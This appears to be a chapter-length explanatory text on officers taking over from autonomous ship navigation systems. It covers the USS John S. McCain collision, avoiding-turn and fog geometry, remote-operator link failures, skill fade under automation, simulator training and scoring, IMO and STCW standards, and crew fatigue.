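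Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* reports that at 5:19 a.m. the commanding officer saw the helmsman struggling to steer and adjust the engines at once, while holding 1 to 4 degrees of right rudder against the current. He ordered a second sailor, the lee helmsman, to take over the throttles at the console beside the wheel. While transferring the throttles, the crew also transferred the steering. The rudder went to the middle position, according to *The Blame Root Cause* (Paradies, 2019). Without right rudder to hold its course, the ship began to turn slowly to port, towards the tanker's path.

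The helmsman's wheel no longer responded, so he reported a loss of steering, although the working controls were within arm's reach. The commanding officer then ordered the ship to slow down, but the transfer had also unlinked the two throttles. The lee helmsman pulled back only the port one, and the starboard propeller made the ship turn faster. Nobody on the bridge was checking how he carried out the order.

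Sailors at an emergency steering station in the stern then took control, but that station was already set to 33 degrees of left rudder, so the rudders swung hard to port. Steering control moved between stations five times in two minutes (The Diplomat, 2017). The ships collided five minutes after the order to split the controls.

The ship had an emergency override button that returned steering to the wheel, and pressing it was the first step in the procedure for lost steering. The NTSB concluded that if the crew had pressed it when the wheel stopped responding, they would have regained control and probably avoided the collision.

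In *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, Soule draws on the NTSB's report to explain why the crew didn't press the button. The helmsman thought it would send control to the stern. The officer of the deck, who was in charge of the watch, thought it only selected a setting called backup manual mode, which she believed the ship was already in, so she skipped the step. The wheel had been in that mode, but the console that now had control was not. Paradies writes that the helmsman did press the button just before the collision, still meaning to send control to the stern, and was surprised to find that his wheel worked. The Navy's report, which Paradies (2017) quotes, says the stern station regained control. In both accounts, the crew regained control too late to avoid the collision.

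### What the Navy case shows about transfer

Backup manual mode had made the accidental transfer possible. In the computer-assisted modes, steering moved between stations only if people at both acted. In backup manual, a person at any station could take it alone. The captain preferred backup manual because he considered it more direct. He also had reason to distrust the newer, computer-assisted modes, since the system had reported more than 60 major steering faults that month, according to gCaptain.

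The NTSB made seven recommendations, which it lists in NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight Led to Fatal Ship Collision* (2019). It asked the Navy to:

- keep such destroyers in computer-assisted steering modes except in an emergency
- write procedures for shifting steering and thrust between all the bridge stations
- explain in the manuals how to link and unlink the throttles
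- make watchkeepers demonstrate that they can use every function, including transfers
- follow a published design standard when modernising the controls
- tell crews when to warn other ships by radio
- adopt the rest rules that apply to merchant seafarers.

The Navy's manual did not fully explain how to split steering and thrust between stations in backup mode, according to ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls Behind the Navy's Worst Maritime Accident in 40 Years*. Journalists found this gap when they later built a digital model of the two consoles. The Navy decided to replace the touch screens with an older design.

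A routine handover should require two people to agree, but an emergency override of an ANS should not depend on agreement, because the software should not be able to block it. An ANS ship therefore needs both a routine transfer that the receiving station confirms and a button that brings steering and engine control to one fixed place, whatever the current mode. The crew must know where that place is. The station that takes over should also start from the rudder's actual position, not from an old order still set there.

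The same need arose in 2023 on a merchant ship leaving its berth under control from the port bridge wing. When the crew transferred steering to the central wheel, the rudder swung hard to port against the pilot's orders. The chief officer pressed the ordinary transfer button several more times. After about a minute, the master used the emergency override and regained control of the rudder, but too late to keep the ship from striking a moored bulk carrier, according to Marine Link. Nobody was hurt. If the officer facing the trawler also spent a minute pressing the wrong button, she would use up nearly all the time she has to spare.

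The NTSB also criticised the decision to rearrange the controls so close to other vessels. An officer who overrides the system because it has missed a trawler can't avoid changing the controls near another vessel, but a company can schedule routine changes for open water. Under the MASS Code, the document describing how the ship operates should set out the procedures and criteria for each change of mode.

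### Turning clear

Once the rudder responds, the officer first looks where she means to go. She searches from dead ahead round to behind the starboard beam, because a ship overtaking on that side would be in the way of her turn. Any vessel on the system's target list is worth avoiding, but the list may not show every vessel.

Then she makes one large turn. Under the COLREGs, a change of course alone is often the most effective action when there is sea room, provided she makes it early and it doesn't bring the ship close to another vessel. The trawler's skipper can easily see a turn of 30 degrees. At night, a skipper who had seen both the red and green sidelights of the approaching ship would now see only the red one, and the two white masthead lights would move apart. A turn of 5 degrees might clear the trawler in theory, but the skipper could mistake it for ordinary wandering and turn the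 same way.

The trawler is moving from right to left, so a turn to starboard takes the ship behind it, where the net is. Even a small trawler may have a few hundred metres of wire out. The planned clearance of nearly half a mile allows for that, but an officer who turns less to save time could pass the boat safely and still catch its gear.

She sounds one short blast to tell vessels in sight that she is altering course to starboard. Two short blasts mean she is altering course to port, and three mean the ship's engine is running astern. At least five short, rapid blasts mean she doubts whether another vessel is doing enough to avoid a collision. She should turn before she tries the radio. A call can help, but the trawler has no transponder and she doesn't know its name, so she has to describe it by position, and a different boat may answer.

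The lack of warning contributed to the collision in the Singapore Strait. Neither ship gave the five-blast signal or called the other by radio, though the destroyer's standing orders required a radio warning when steering failed. The tanker's master saw the destroyer turning his way but at first expected it to pass ahead, according to Professional Mariner. He slowed only when a collision looked likely. The Navy's safety command concludes that the destroyer's bridge team was so absorbed in the ship's controls that it lost track of the traffic. On a bridge with two people, one should handle the transfer of control while the other keeps a lookout.

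After the ship turns, the trawler's bearing should move steadily to the left. If it stops moving, the ship has to turn further or slow down. The COLREGs require the crew to keep checking the trawler, and the ships they have just turned towards, until each is finally past and clear.

### When a late turn is worse than slowing down

To turn late, the officer needs to know exactly where the other vessel is. Suppose the ship is in fog at 18 knots, and the officer hears a trawler's signal somewhere ahead. The trawler has stopped 0.4 nautical miles (741 metres) ahead and 150 metres to the right of the ship's track, so the ship would pass clear if it held its course.

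She puts the rudder hard to starboard, since most avoiding turns go that way. Say that the ship runs on for 400 metres and then follows a circle with a radius of 500 metres, which is roughly what the manoeuvring standards allow a ship of this length. The centre of the circle is 500 metres to the right and 400 metres ahead of where she gave the order. The boat's distance from that centre is

√(350² + 341²) ≈ 489 metres

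so the ship's track passes about 11 metres from it. The ship is some 30 metres wide and hits the boat. Her turn has produced the collision.

In fog, a crew that hears another ship's signal ahead must slow to the lowest speed at which their ship can still steer, and stop if necessary, unless they have established that there is no risk of collision. This rule is useful when the officer doesn't yet know which way is safe.

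But slowing has to start early as well. If the ship needs 3,000 metres to stop from 18 knots, full astern slows it only to 15.6 knots over those 741 metres, and running the propeller astern makes the rudder less effective. The speed she chose before hearing anything matters more than what she does afterwards. If the ship had entered the fog at 8 knots, the same braking force would have stopped it in about 600 metres, before it reached the boat.

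If the same boat were in plain sight dead ahead at 0.4 miles, a hard turn would be better. It would take the middle of the ship about 105 metres clear of the boat, while a ship that only braked would hit it at more than 15 knots. The crew should therefore turn hard if they can see the boat and the water beside it, and otherwise slow down and hold their heading until they know where the boat is.

### Overriding from ashore

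An operator in a remote operations centre has to do all of this through a communications link. Zhang and colleagues distinguish remote supervision, where an operator monitors the ship and intervenes when necessary, from remote control, where the operator steers it in real time. Their review found that unsafe human actions cluster around handovers and emergencies. An unprompted override is usually both a handover and an emergency.

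Delay is probably the smallest problem for a large ship. If two seconds pass between an event at sea and the effect of the operator's response, the ship moves 19 metres, and in a moderate turn its heading changes by about one degree. That would matter when berthing, but not when turning to avoid a trawler a mile away. A frozen picture is more dangerous than a delayed one, because a still image of calm water looks much like live video. A running clock on the video would show that the picture had frozen.

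The remote operator's limited view is a bigger handicap. A forward camera that covers 60 degrees shows only 30 degrees on each side of the bow, so an operator about to turn 30 degrees to starboard can't see what lies beyond the new heading. The operator has to take time to find the right camera or check the radar image, whereas an officer on the bridge could just turn her head. The operator also can't signal unless the ship has remote controls for its whistle and a relay for its radio.

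The most serious case is a link that fails halfway through the turn. Suppose the operator ordered a turn to starboard with the trawler 1.2 miles ahead, and the link failed a minute later. What happens next depends on the kind of order and on what the designers told the ship to do without one:

| Rule for a lost link | Result for the trawler |
|---|---|
| The ANS resumes the planned route | The ship turns back towards it |
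| The ship holds the last rudder angle | The ship clears it but circles through other traffic |
| The ship completes the ordered 30-degree change of heading | The ship passes nearly half a mile clear |
| The ship goes full astern at once | The ship keeps moving for over a mile, with little control of its heading |

An operator should therefore send a new heading instead of steering by rudder, so that the ship can finish the turn on its own. The ship could then slow down, provided the software doesn't treat the return of the link as permission to rejoin the route. For communications lost after a security incident, IMO asks in the Code that the ship enter an appropriate fallback state and stay in it until people have restored secure communications and control. That is sound, but a fallback state based on the ANS picture would be unsafe here, because the trawler is still missing from that picture.

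If the link fails before the operator has sent any order, the ship keeps heading for the trawler. With 1 minute 10 seconds to spare, a one-minute outage leaves 10 seconds. Someone on board who can take control doesn't need the link. On an uncrewed ship, the operator should send the order first and refine it later.

### Handing control back

The officer shouldn't return the ship to autonomous control just because the trawler is past and clear. The conditions that hid this trawler may hide the next one, and fishing boats often work in groups. If she suspects that glare, fog or heavy sea clutter was the cause, she should keep manual control until the conditions change or the ship has left the fishing ground. If the displayed position was wrong, she has no reason to trust the system anywhere until she has found out why.

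She also has to consider what the ANS will do first when she hands back control. The ship is now about half a mile to the right of its route, and the ANS may turn left at once to rejoin it. With the trawler still on the port side, that could take the ship back towards the trawler or across its net. She can wait until the trawler is well behind, or choose a point several miles further on for the ship to rejoin the route. Before she hands over, the display should show the planned track, and she should check it against the view from the window.

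Returning control to the autonomous system deserves the same care as taking it. The officer says aloud which functions she is returning, checks that the display shows each of them under autonomous control, and watches the ship's first turn. If she returns the steering but forgets that the engine is still in manual, the next avoiding manoeuvre may rely on a reduction in speed that does not happen.

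Anyone who takes over control needs time to understand the situation. When command moves to a ROC or between ROCs, IMO asks that the new master have enough time and information before assuming responsibility. So a master who has just arrived on the bridge, or an operator at the start of a shift, should not take over the ship during an avoiding turn.

### Recording the miss

The override may look in the ship's computer data like an officer leaving a clear route for no reason. Unless she records what she saw, the system's manufacturer may well count it as needless.

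She should save the voyage recorder's data and the raw radar and camera recordings before newer data replace them. She should then note the time, the trawler's bearing and distance when she first saw it, the visibility, the sea state, and whether the trawler ever appeared on the target list. A photograph of the display and another of the view outside would settle most later arguments. She should also write down the radar settings, since her clutter suppression may have erased the echo. With these records, engineers can replay the approach and find the stage where the system lost the trawler.

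| What the recordings show | Where the fault probably lies | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No echo on the radar and nothing in the video | The sensors | A different kind of sensor, or tighter limits on where the system may operate |
| A visible echo or image, but no detection | Detection thresholds or the training of the image software | New settings or more training images |
| Repeated detections, but no track | Tracking rules | Fewer detections required before a track starts |
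| A track that merged with another vessel's | Fusion | Stricter tests for combining tracks |
| A correct track, but no avoiding action | Classification, prediction or planning | Corrected rules, tested on the same encounter |

A lower threshold also picks up more waves, so the engineers should test the changed software on recordings of ordinary voyages as well as this one. Until the engineers have a fix, the maker should warn every other ship with the same software that it misses wooden trawlers in low sun, so that crews can take over before reaching a fishing ground.

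## Keeping the skill to take over

An officer who has avoided a trawler that the ANS missed may sail for years before the system misses another collision risk. Meanwhile, the system makes nearly all of the avoiding turns, so she gets little practice at taking over. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem among people who run industrial plants.

A designer who thinks people are unreliable will automate as much as possible. According to a passage quoted in Inner Airmanship's *Isn't It Ironic, Don't You Think* (2018), the designer's own errors can then cause trouble, and the operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. One of those tasks is taking over when the automation fails, which requires manual skill to steady the process and mental skill to work out what is wrong.

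Bainbridge cited studies in which plant operators moved a process from one level to another. Experienced operators did it smoothly with very few adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshot the target and made the process oscillate around it. Such skills fade without use, so an expert who has only monitored the automation for a long time may perform like a beginner. The better the automation works, the less practice its operators get, so she concluded that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training.

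An officer who stands two watches a day for four months and alters course for another vessel once per watch makes about 240 of these turns, or none if the autonomous navigation system makes them all.

### Five skills that need practice

| Skill | In the trawler case | What happens to it while an ANS steers |
|---|---|---|
| Lookout | Seeing the boat, its lights or its echo | She can still practise it, but usually nothing goes wrong when she doesn't |
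| Judging an encounter without computed advice | Recognising a collision course from the steady bearing | The display gives the answer before she has worked it out |
| Ship handling | Starting a large enough turn in time | The system makes the turns |
| Knowing the system's limits | Remembering that it often misses small boats without transponders | She sees mostly its successes, and a software update may change the limits |
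| Readiness to contradict it | Acting although the display is clear | Each correct turn gives her less reason to doubt the next one |

Judging an encounter by eye may be the hardest of these skills to teach. A contributor to *Losing the Plot*, a discussion on a mariners' forum, contrasts it with lashing cargo, which new officers are willing to learn because they know they can't do it. But they already know how to judge collision risk more precisely with instruments, so they see no reason to learn a cruder method. This is one mariner's opinion, but it suggests that an instructor should begin with a case in which the precise method gives the wrong answer.

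### Evidence from navigators and pilots

*Measurement and Analysis of Officer of the Deck Competency* (Cunha and Dearth, 2019) analysed a test of 164 randomly selected officers of the deck from 61 US Navy ships. These officers, the Navy's counterpart to officers of the watch, reported their experience, sat written exams and then took charge of a simulated bridge while a former commanding officer graded them. Those with more days on deck scored higher, as did those who had carried out more demanding operations such as anchoring or passing through a strait.

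Participation was mandatory, so the sample isn't limited to keen volunteers. But the results show only that experience and skill are correlated. Motivated officers may both seek out more watches and perform better, and some officers with little time at sea did very well. The only measure of recent practice was the time since a course in bridge teamwork, and that time did not predict the scores. Cunha and Dearth consider it a poor measure and recommend recording the time since each officer last handled a ship.

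The Navy already treats the skill as one that fades without practice. An officer who has not stood a particular watch for 45 days must take extra steps to regain proficiency, and must meet further requirements after 90 days. A merchant officer's leave can easily last longer than 45 days. The Navy's rule counts time on watch, so an officer who spent every watch supervising an ANS could meet it without ever turning the ship manually.

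Aviation has better evidence on recent practice. Cunha and Dearth cite a 1990 study by Hammon and Horowitz, in which military pilots who had flown in the previous week dropped manually aimed bombs closer to the target. Hammon and Horowitz attributed up to a quarter of a pilot's proficiency to recent practice and the rest to career hours. An officer's ship handling may well fade more slowly, because aiming a bomb takes fast, fine control, whereas an officer turning a large ship gives one order and waits.

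A later experiment, reported by Stephen Casner and colleagues in 2014, is closer to the officer's problem. Sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their hand-flying had held up fairly well, even among those who rarely practised it. They had more trouble with the mental work, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. An officer likewise has to keep track of the traffic in her head and notice when an instrument is wrong.

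Ship's officers probably lose skill too, but perhaps at a different rate. Airline pilots fly in pairs and take regular simulator checks, and most merchant officers have nothing comparable. Research on truck drivers, which Cunha and Dearth also review, found that experience predicted safety better than age did. But those drivers steer all day, so the research doesn't show what happens when a person stops steering. Nobody seems to have tested the same ship's officers before and after several months with an ANS.

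### What a five-minute briefing changed

*Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* (2025) reports an experiment at Newcastle University with 30 qualified officers and 30 cadets, all with at least a year at sea. Half of each group watched a five-minute video about situational awareness, automation bias and complacency. The other half watched one about autopilots, electronic charts and radar.

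Each participant then took a 30-minute watch in a bridge simulator, with paperwork to do. After 12 and a half minutes, the gyrocompass began to drift and took the ship off course while the main heading display looked normal, as in the experiment by Chan and colleagues. The drift was slower this time, at one degree a minute. If nobody acted, an alarm sounded 12 and a half minutes after the drift began.

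| Group, 15 people each | Noticed the fault | Noticed it before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Officers, video on behaviour | 10 | 6 |
| Cadets, video on behaviour | 5 | 2 |
| Officers, video on equipment | 3 | 1 |
| Cadets, video on equipment | 0 | 0 |

(These counts follow from the published percentages if two group labels were swapped in one sentence; otherwise the figures do not add up.)

Half of the people who watched the video on behaviour noticed the fault, compared with a tenth of the others. Cadets who watched it did at least as well as officers who watched the technical video. That is a large effect for five minutes of training, and workload did not appear to increase.

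The last column matters most for a danger that produces no alarm. Although the better-prepared group had recently been warned about complacency, 22 of its 30 members noticed nothing until the alarm. Only 3 of all 60 participants went on to diagnose the fault correctly.

The experiment can't show how long the benefit lasts, because everyone watched the video immediately before the exercise. The researchers suggest testing again after an hour, a day or a week, but an officer may need the lesson several months into a contract. The experiment also had no group without any training, and participants may have taken a video about misplaced trust as a hint that something was about to fail. A short reminder at the start of each watch would take little effort and be worth trying, though crews might soon stop listening to it.

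### Exercises for a danger the system has missed

Ordinary simulator training can easily leave out the case where the autonomous navigation system (ANS) misses a trawler, because simulators often use the same list of ships to generate the view from the window, the radar picture and the target display. The instructor needs a way to change only what the ANS receives. One version of the exercise removes a boat from the target list but leaves its echo on the radar. A harder version also removes the echo, so the crew can see the boat only through the window. A third lists the boat half a mile from its true position.

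Exercises for remote operators should also include poor video and a failing link. Ramidi (2026), in *The MASS Code*, recommends training on difficult handovers with degraded sensor data, interrupted communications and incomplete information. He would judge operators on how good their decisions were, when they intervened and how well they recovered, not just on whether they remembered the procedure.

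A crew can practise part of taking over without a simulator. In *A Bridge Crew's AI Alert Must Become a Judgment Drill* (November 2026), Tsipursky proposes giving a trainee a reassuring summary from a watchkeeping assistant, then a conflicting observation from a separate source. The trainee has to explain the discrepancy before deciding which to trust. The instructor checks whether the trainee can state what the summary claims, identify observations that would confirm or contradict it, name what remains unknown, and say when to involve the officer or master with authority to decide.

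This drill trains officers to be ready to contradict the system, which software familiarisation usually neglects. Tsipursky offers it as a hypothetical exercise and reports no trial. Its main weakness is that the instructor supplies the conflicting observation, whereas at sea the officer has to make it herself. The drill should therefore come before simulator runs rather than replace them.

Regular manual watches keep up the other skills. If the officer turns off the ANS for one watch in eight, she makes about 30 of the 240 avoiding turns herself during her four months aboard. The master can choose watches with good visibility and moderate traffic, and leave the collision alarms on. On other watches, the officer can judge each approaching vessel by eye and say what she would do before she looks at the system's plan. This practises her judgement without changing how the ship is steered, and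 she can investigate any disagreement with the plan.

### How to score the exercises

An exercise in which the system is always wrong teaches people to take over every time. In the ferry-crossing study, two of the participants' needless overrides brought ships dangerously close together. The system should therefore work properly in most runs, and the instructor should score both sensitivity and specificity.

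Suppose two officers each complete 12 runs, of which 4 need an override:

| | Needed overrides made | Unneeded overrides avoided | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First officer | 4 of 4 | 5 of 8 | 100% | 63% |
| Second officer | 2 of 4 | 8 of 8 | 50% | 100% |

If an exam counted only missed dangers, the first officer would pass and the second would fail. Overall accuracy would rank the second officer higher, at 83% against 75%. The first officer needs practice in working out what else the system may be avoiding, and the second needs practice in looking outside and acting on what she sees.

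A dozen simulator runs can reveal an officer's habits but are too few to certify the officer. Someone who catches 9 out of 10 boats that the system missed could have a long-run catch rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%. A company can learn more by pooling the results of all its officers, and it should use them mainly to improve the training. Officers will probably catch a smaller share at sea than in the simulator, because people who know they are in an exercise expect something to go wrong. Instructors can reduce this effect by occasionally including a boat that the system misses in a course on another subject.

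### One exercise from briefing to debrief

The trainee takes the watch on a simulated version of the ship in the running case, again at 18 knots on a clear afternoon. In the briefing, the instructor tells her the system misses about half of small boats without transponders, and the master's standing orders allow her to take control if she doubts it has detected a vessel. The instructor also says the system may be right or wrong in any run. The trainee can telephone the master, played by a second instructor, and has a cargo report to finish.

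In the first run, a ferry crosses from the right. The ANS lists it and turns early enough to pass behind it. The trainee checks that the bearing is changing and correctly leaves the system alone.

In the second run, a trawler is drifting dead ahead. It is visible through the window from 3 miles, but the instructor has removed it from the target list.

| Time since the boat came into view | Distance | What the trainee does |
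|---|---|---|
| 0 min | 3.0 miles | Works on the cargo report |
| 2 min | 2.4 miles | Sees the boat and says so aloud |
| 3 min | 2.1 miles | Has confirmed that its bearing is steady and that it is not on the list |
| 5 min | 1.5 miles | Stops waiting for the ANS to turn and begins to take control |
| 5 min 30 s | 1.35 miles | Has control and orders a 30-degree turn to starboard |

The turning formula used earlier gives a passing distance of about 0.53 miles from the boat. That is a good result, but she waited two minutes before giving the order. If she had waited two more, the boat would have been 0.75 miles away when she gave it, and no turn on the same circle would have cleared the boat by more than 0.28 miles.

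The third run uses the earlier case of the two stopped fishing boats, and the system has listed both. The trainee remembers the previous run, takes control and cuts the system's 40-degree turn to 20 degrees, which brings the ship very close to the second boat.

In the debrief, before showing her any replay, the instructor asks when she first saw each vessel, what she thought the system was doing, and how close she thinks she came to the second boat. Then they watch the replay with the view from the window and the target list side by side.

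For the second run, the instructor asks Tsipursky's questions. The display showed only that the system was tracking nothing ahead, and she could see from the window that the water was not clear. She did not know whether other boats were also missing from the display, or whether this one would start to move. She had time to call the master, but should not have waited for him past the 1.35-mile mark.

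She says she waited two minutes for the ANS to turn because it had always turned before. But after three minutes she knew that the boat was not on the list, so she had no reason to expect the system to turn for it. In the third run she made the opposite mistake. The trawler was on the list, the ship was already turning away from it, and she had time to check what lay to starboard.

The instructor records one override that was needed, one that was not, and one case where the crew rightly left the system alone. She repeats the exercise some weeks later with different boats and the runs in a different order, because seeing the system fail in one run will make anyone more suspicious in the next.

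### What the standards require

The STCW Convention already covers much of the basic skill. Officers must show that they can keep a safe watch, apply the collision regulations and handle a ship, and must know the dangers of relying too much on automatic radar plotting. They normally renew their certificates every five years, most simply by showing 12 months of sea service in that period. A year spent supervising an ANS would ordinarily count as much towards this as a year spent making the decisions themselves.

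In chapter 14 of the MASS Code, IMO adds several provisions:

- The crew on board should hold the usual STCW qualifications and have extra training in the ship's autonomous and remote systems.
- Remote operators should have qualifications at least equal to the STCW standard, plus training in remote operation and familiarisation with each ship they are assigned to.
- Where a ship uses a ROC, its crew and the remote operators should train together for emergencies and system failures.
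- A flag state may accept experience in a ROC as equivalent to sea service when a remote operator renews a certificate.

The joint drills would help with the transfer of control. But a company could run all of them with announced failures, because the chapter does not specifically require practice with a target that the system has missed. The renewal provision also lets an operator keep a certificate for years without standing a watch at sea. That may be reasonable for someone who will only work ashore, but less so for someone who may later return to a ship's bridge.

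According to IMO, the Maritime Safety Committee agreed on a three-step approach in May 2026. The first step was to put high-level provisions in the voluntary Code. The next two are to write guidance during the experience-building phase and then develop mandatory standards for crews on board and ashore. Until those standards exist, each flag state has to decide what "additional training" should contain. One delegation warned that there was still too little experience with remote operations centres to decide whether a flag state could treat one as an extension of the bridge.

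Maritime UK's *MASS UK Industry Conduct Principles and Code of Practice Version 7* gives a more detailed list of competences at support, operational and management level, with a period of supervised practice for each. At the operational level, a person must be able to explain how to intervene in each autonomous system and the limits of AI in decisions about avoiding collisions, and must be able to judge collision risk from the sensors. Managers must set up ways to check information from AI and prepare their teams for a range of emergencies.

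These lists are more relevant to the missed trawler than chapter 14 is, especially the items on validation and the limits of AI. But a candidate could explain those limits and still trust an empty display, as the poor results of the technical video in Newcastle suggest. Maritime UK's competence tables set no minimum sensitivity or specificity and no interval for repeating the practice.

### Can training replace practice at sea?

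Supporters of smaller crews can argue that sea time is a poor way to prepare for a rare event. A simulator can show an officer a dozen boats that the autonomous system has missed in a week, probably more than she would knowingly meet in a career. In the ferry experiment by Veitch and colleagues, professional navigators handled takeovers no better overall than video-game players. A smaller crew might also give each officer more practice, because fewer people share the watches. Cunha and Dearth describe American warships with so many junior officers that they had to compete for time on watch.

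The opposing view is that only regular work at sea maintains the skill. In the Navy test, more days on deck correlated with better scores. A half-hour simulator run can't reproduce the tenth quiet night in a row, or the reluctance to wake a tired master. A smaller crew gives each officer more practice only if the officers make the decisions themselves. If the ANS makes them, each officer supervises for more hours without making any more turns.

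In the studies of jet pilots that Cunha and Dearth review, pilots who trained in simulators as well as aircraft did better than those who trained only in aircraft, although critics object that such comparisons often give the simulator group more training in total. The argument for combining simulator training with practice at sea is stronger for ships, because crews can safely practise responding to an ANS that misses a trawler only in a simulator, but need time on a real ship to keep up the daily habit of looking outside.

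No one has shown that a course can replace practice at sea. A company that promises this could test the claim by giving two groups of officers the same course, scheduling manual watches for only one group, and testing both with hidden targets after one, three and six months. If the groups scored equally well, the case for manual watches would be much weaker.

### Fatigue, crew size and ships per operator

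The number of watchkeeping officers limits what even good training can achieve. STCW requires that a watchkeeper get at least 77 hours of rest a week, which leaves at most 91 hours for work. If two officers share the watches around the clock, each stands watch for 84 hours a week and has 7 left for cargo, paperwork and drills. With three officers, each stands watch for 56 hours and has 35 left. A company that cuts from three officers to two because it has an autonomous navigation system therefore removes most of their time for training and leaves them more tired.

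Under the MASS Code, the minimum crew, including remote operators as well as people on board, should be large enough to avoid fatigue and respond effectively to emergencies. The number needed for emergencies is easy to underestimate, because a lone officer, however well practised, cannot steer by hand and keep a proper lookout at the same time.

Ashore, the corresponding limit is how many ships need the same person at once. If each of n ships independently needs the operator's full attention for a share p of the time, the share of time when two or more need it is

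1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − n·p·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

| Ships per operator | Quiet conditions, p = 5% | Fog, p = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7% of the time, or 10 minutes a day | 22%, or about 5 hours a day |
| 6 | 3.3% of the time, or 47 minutes a day | 58%, or about 14 hours a day |

In quiet conditions, six ships together take up only 30% of the operator's time on average, but the same six would overwhelm the operator in fog. Ramidi makes this argument in general terms and recommends staffing remote centres for credible worst cases instead of average workload.

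The values of p are invented and cover only ships known to need attention. To find a trawler the system has missed, the operator also has to look at the ships that seem to need none. A remote centre could therefore assign each operator fewer ships when fog or fishing boats are likely, and keep another qualified operator free to take over some of them.
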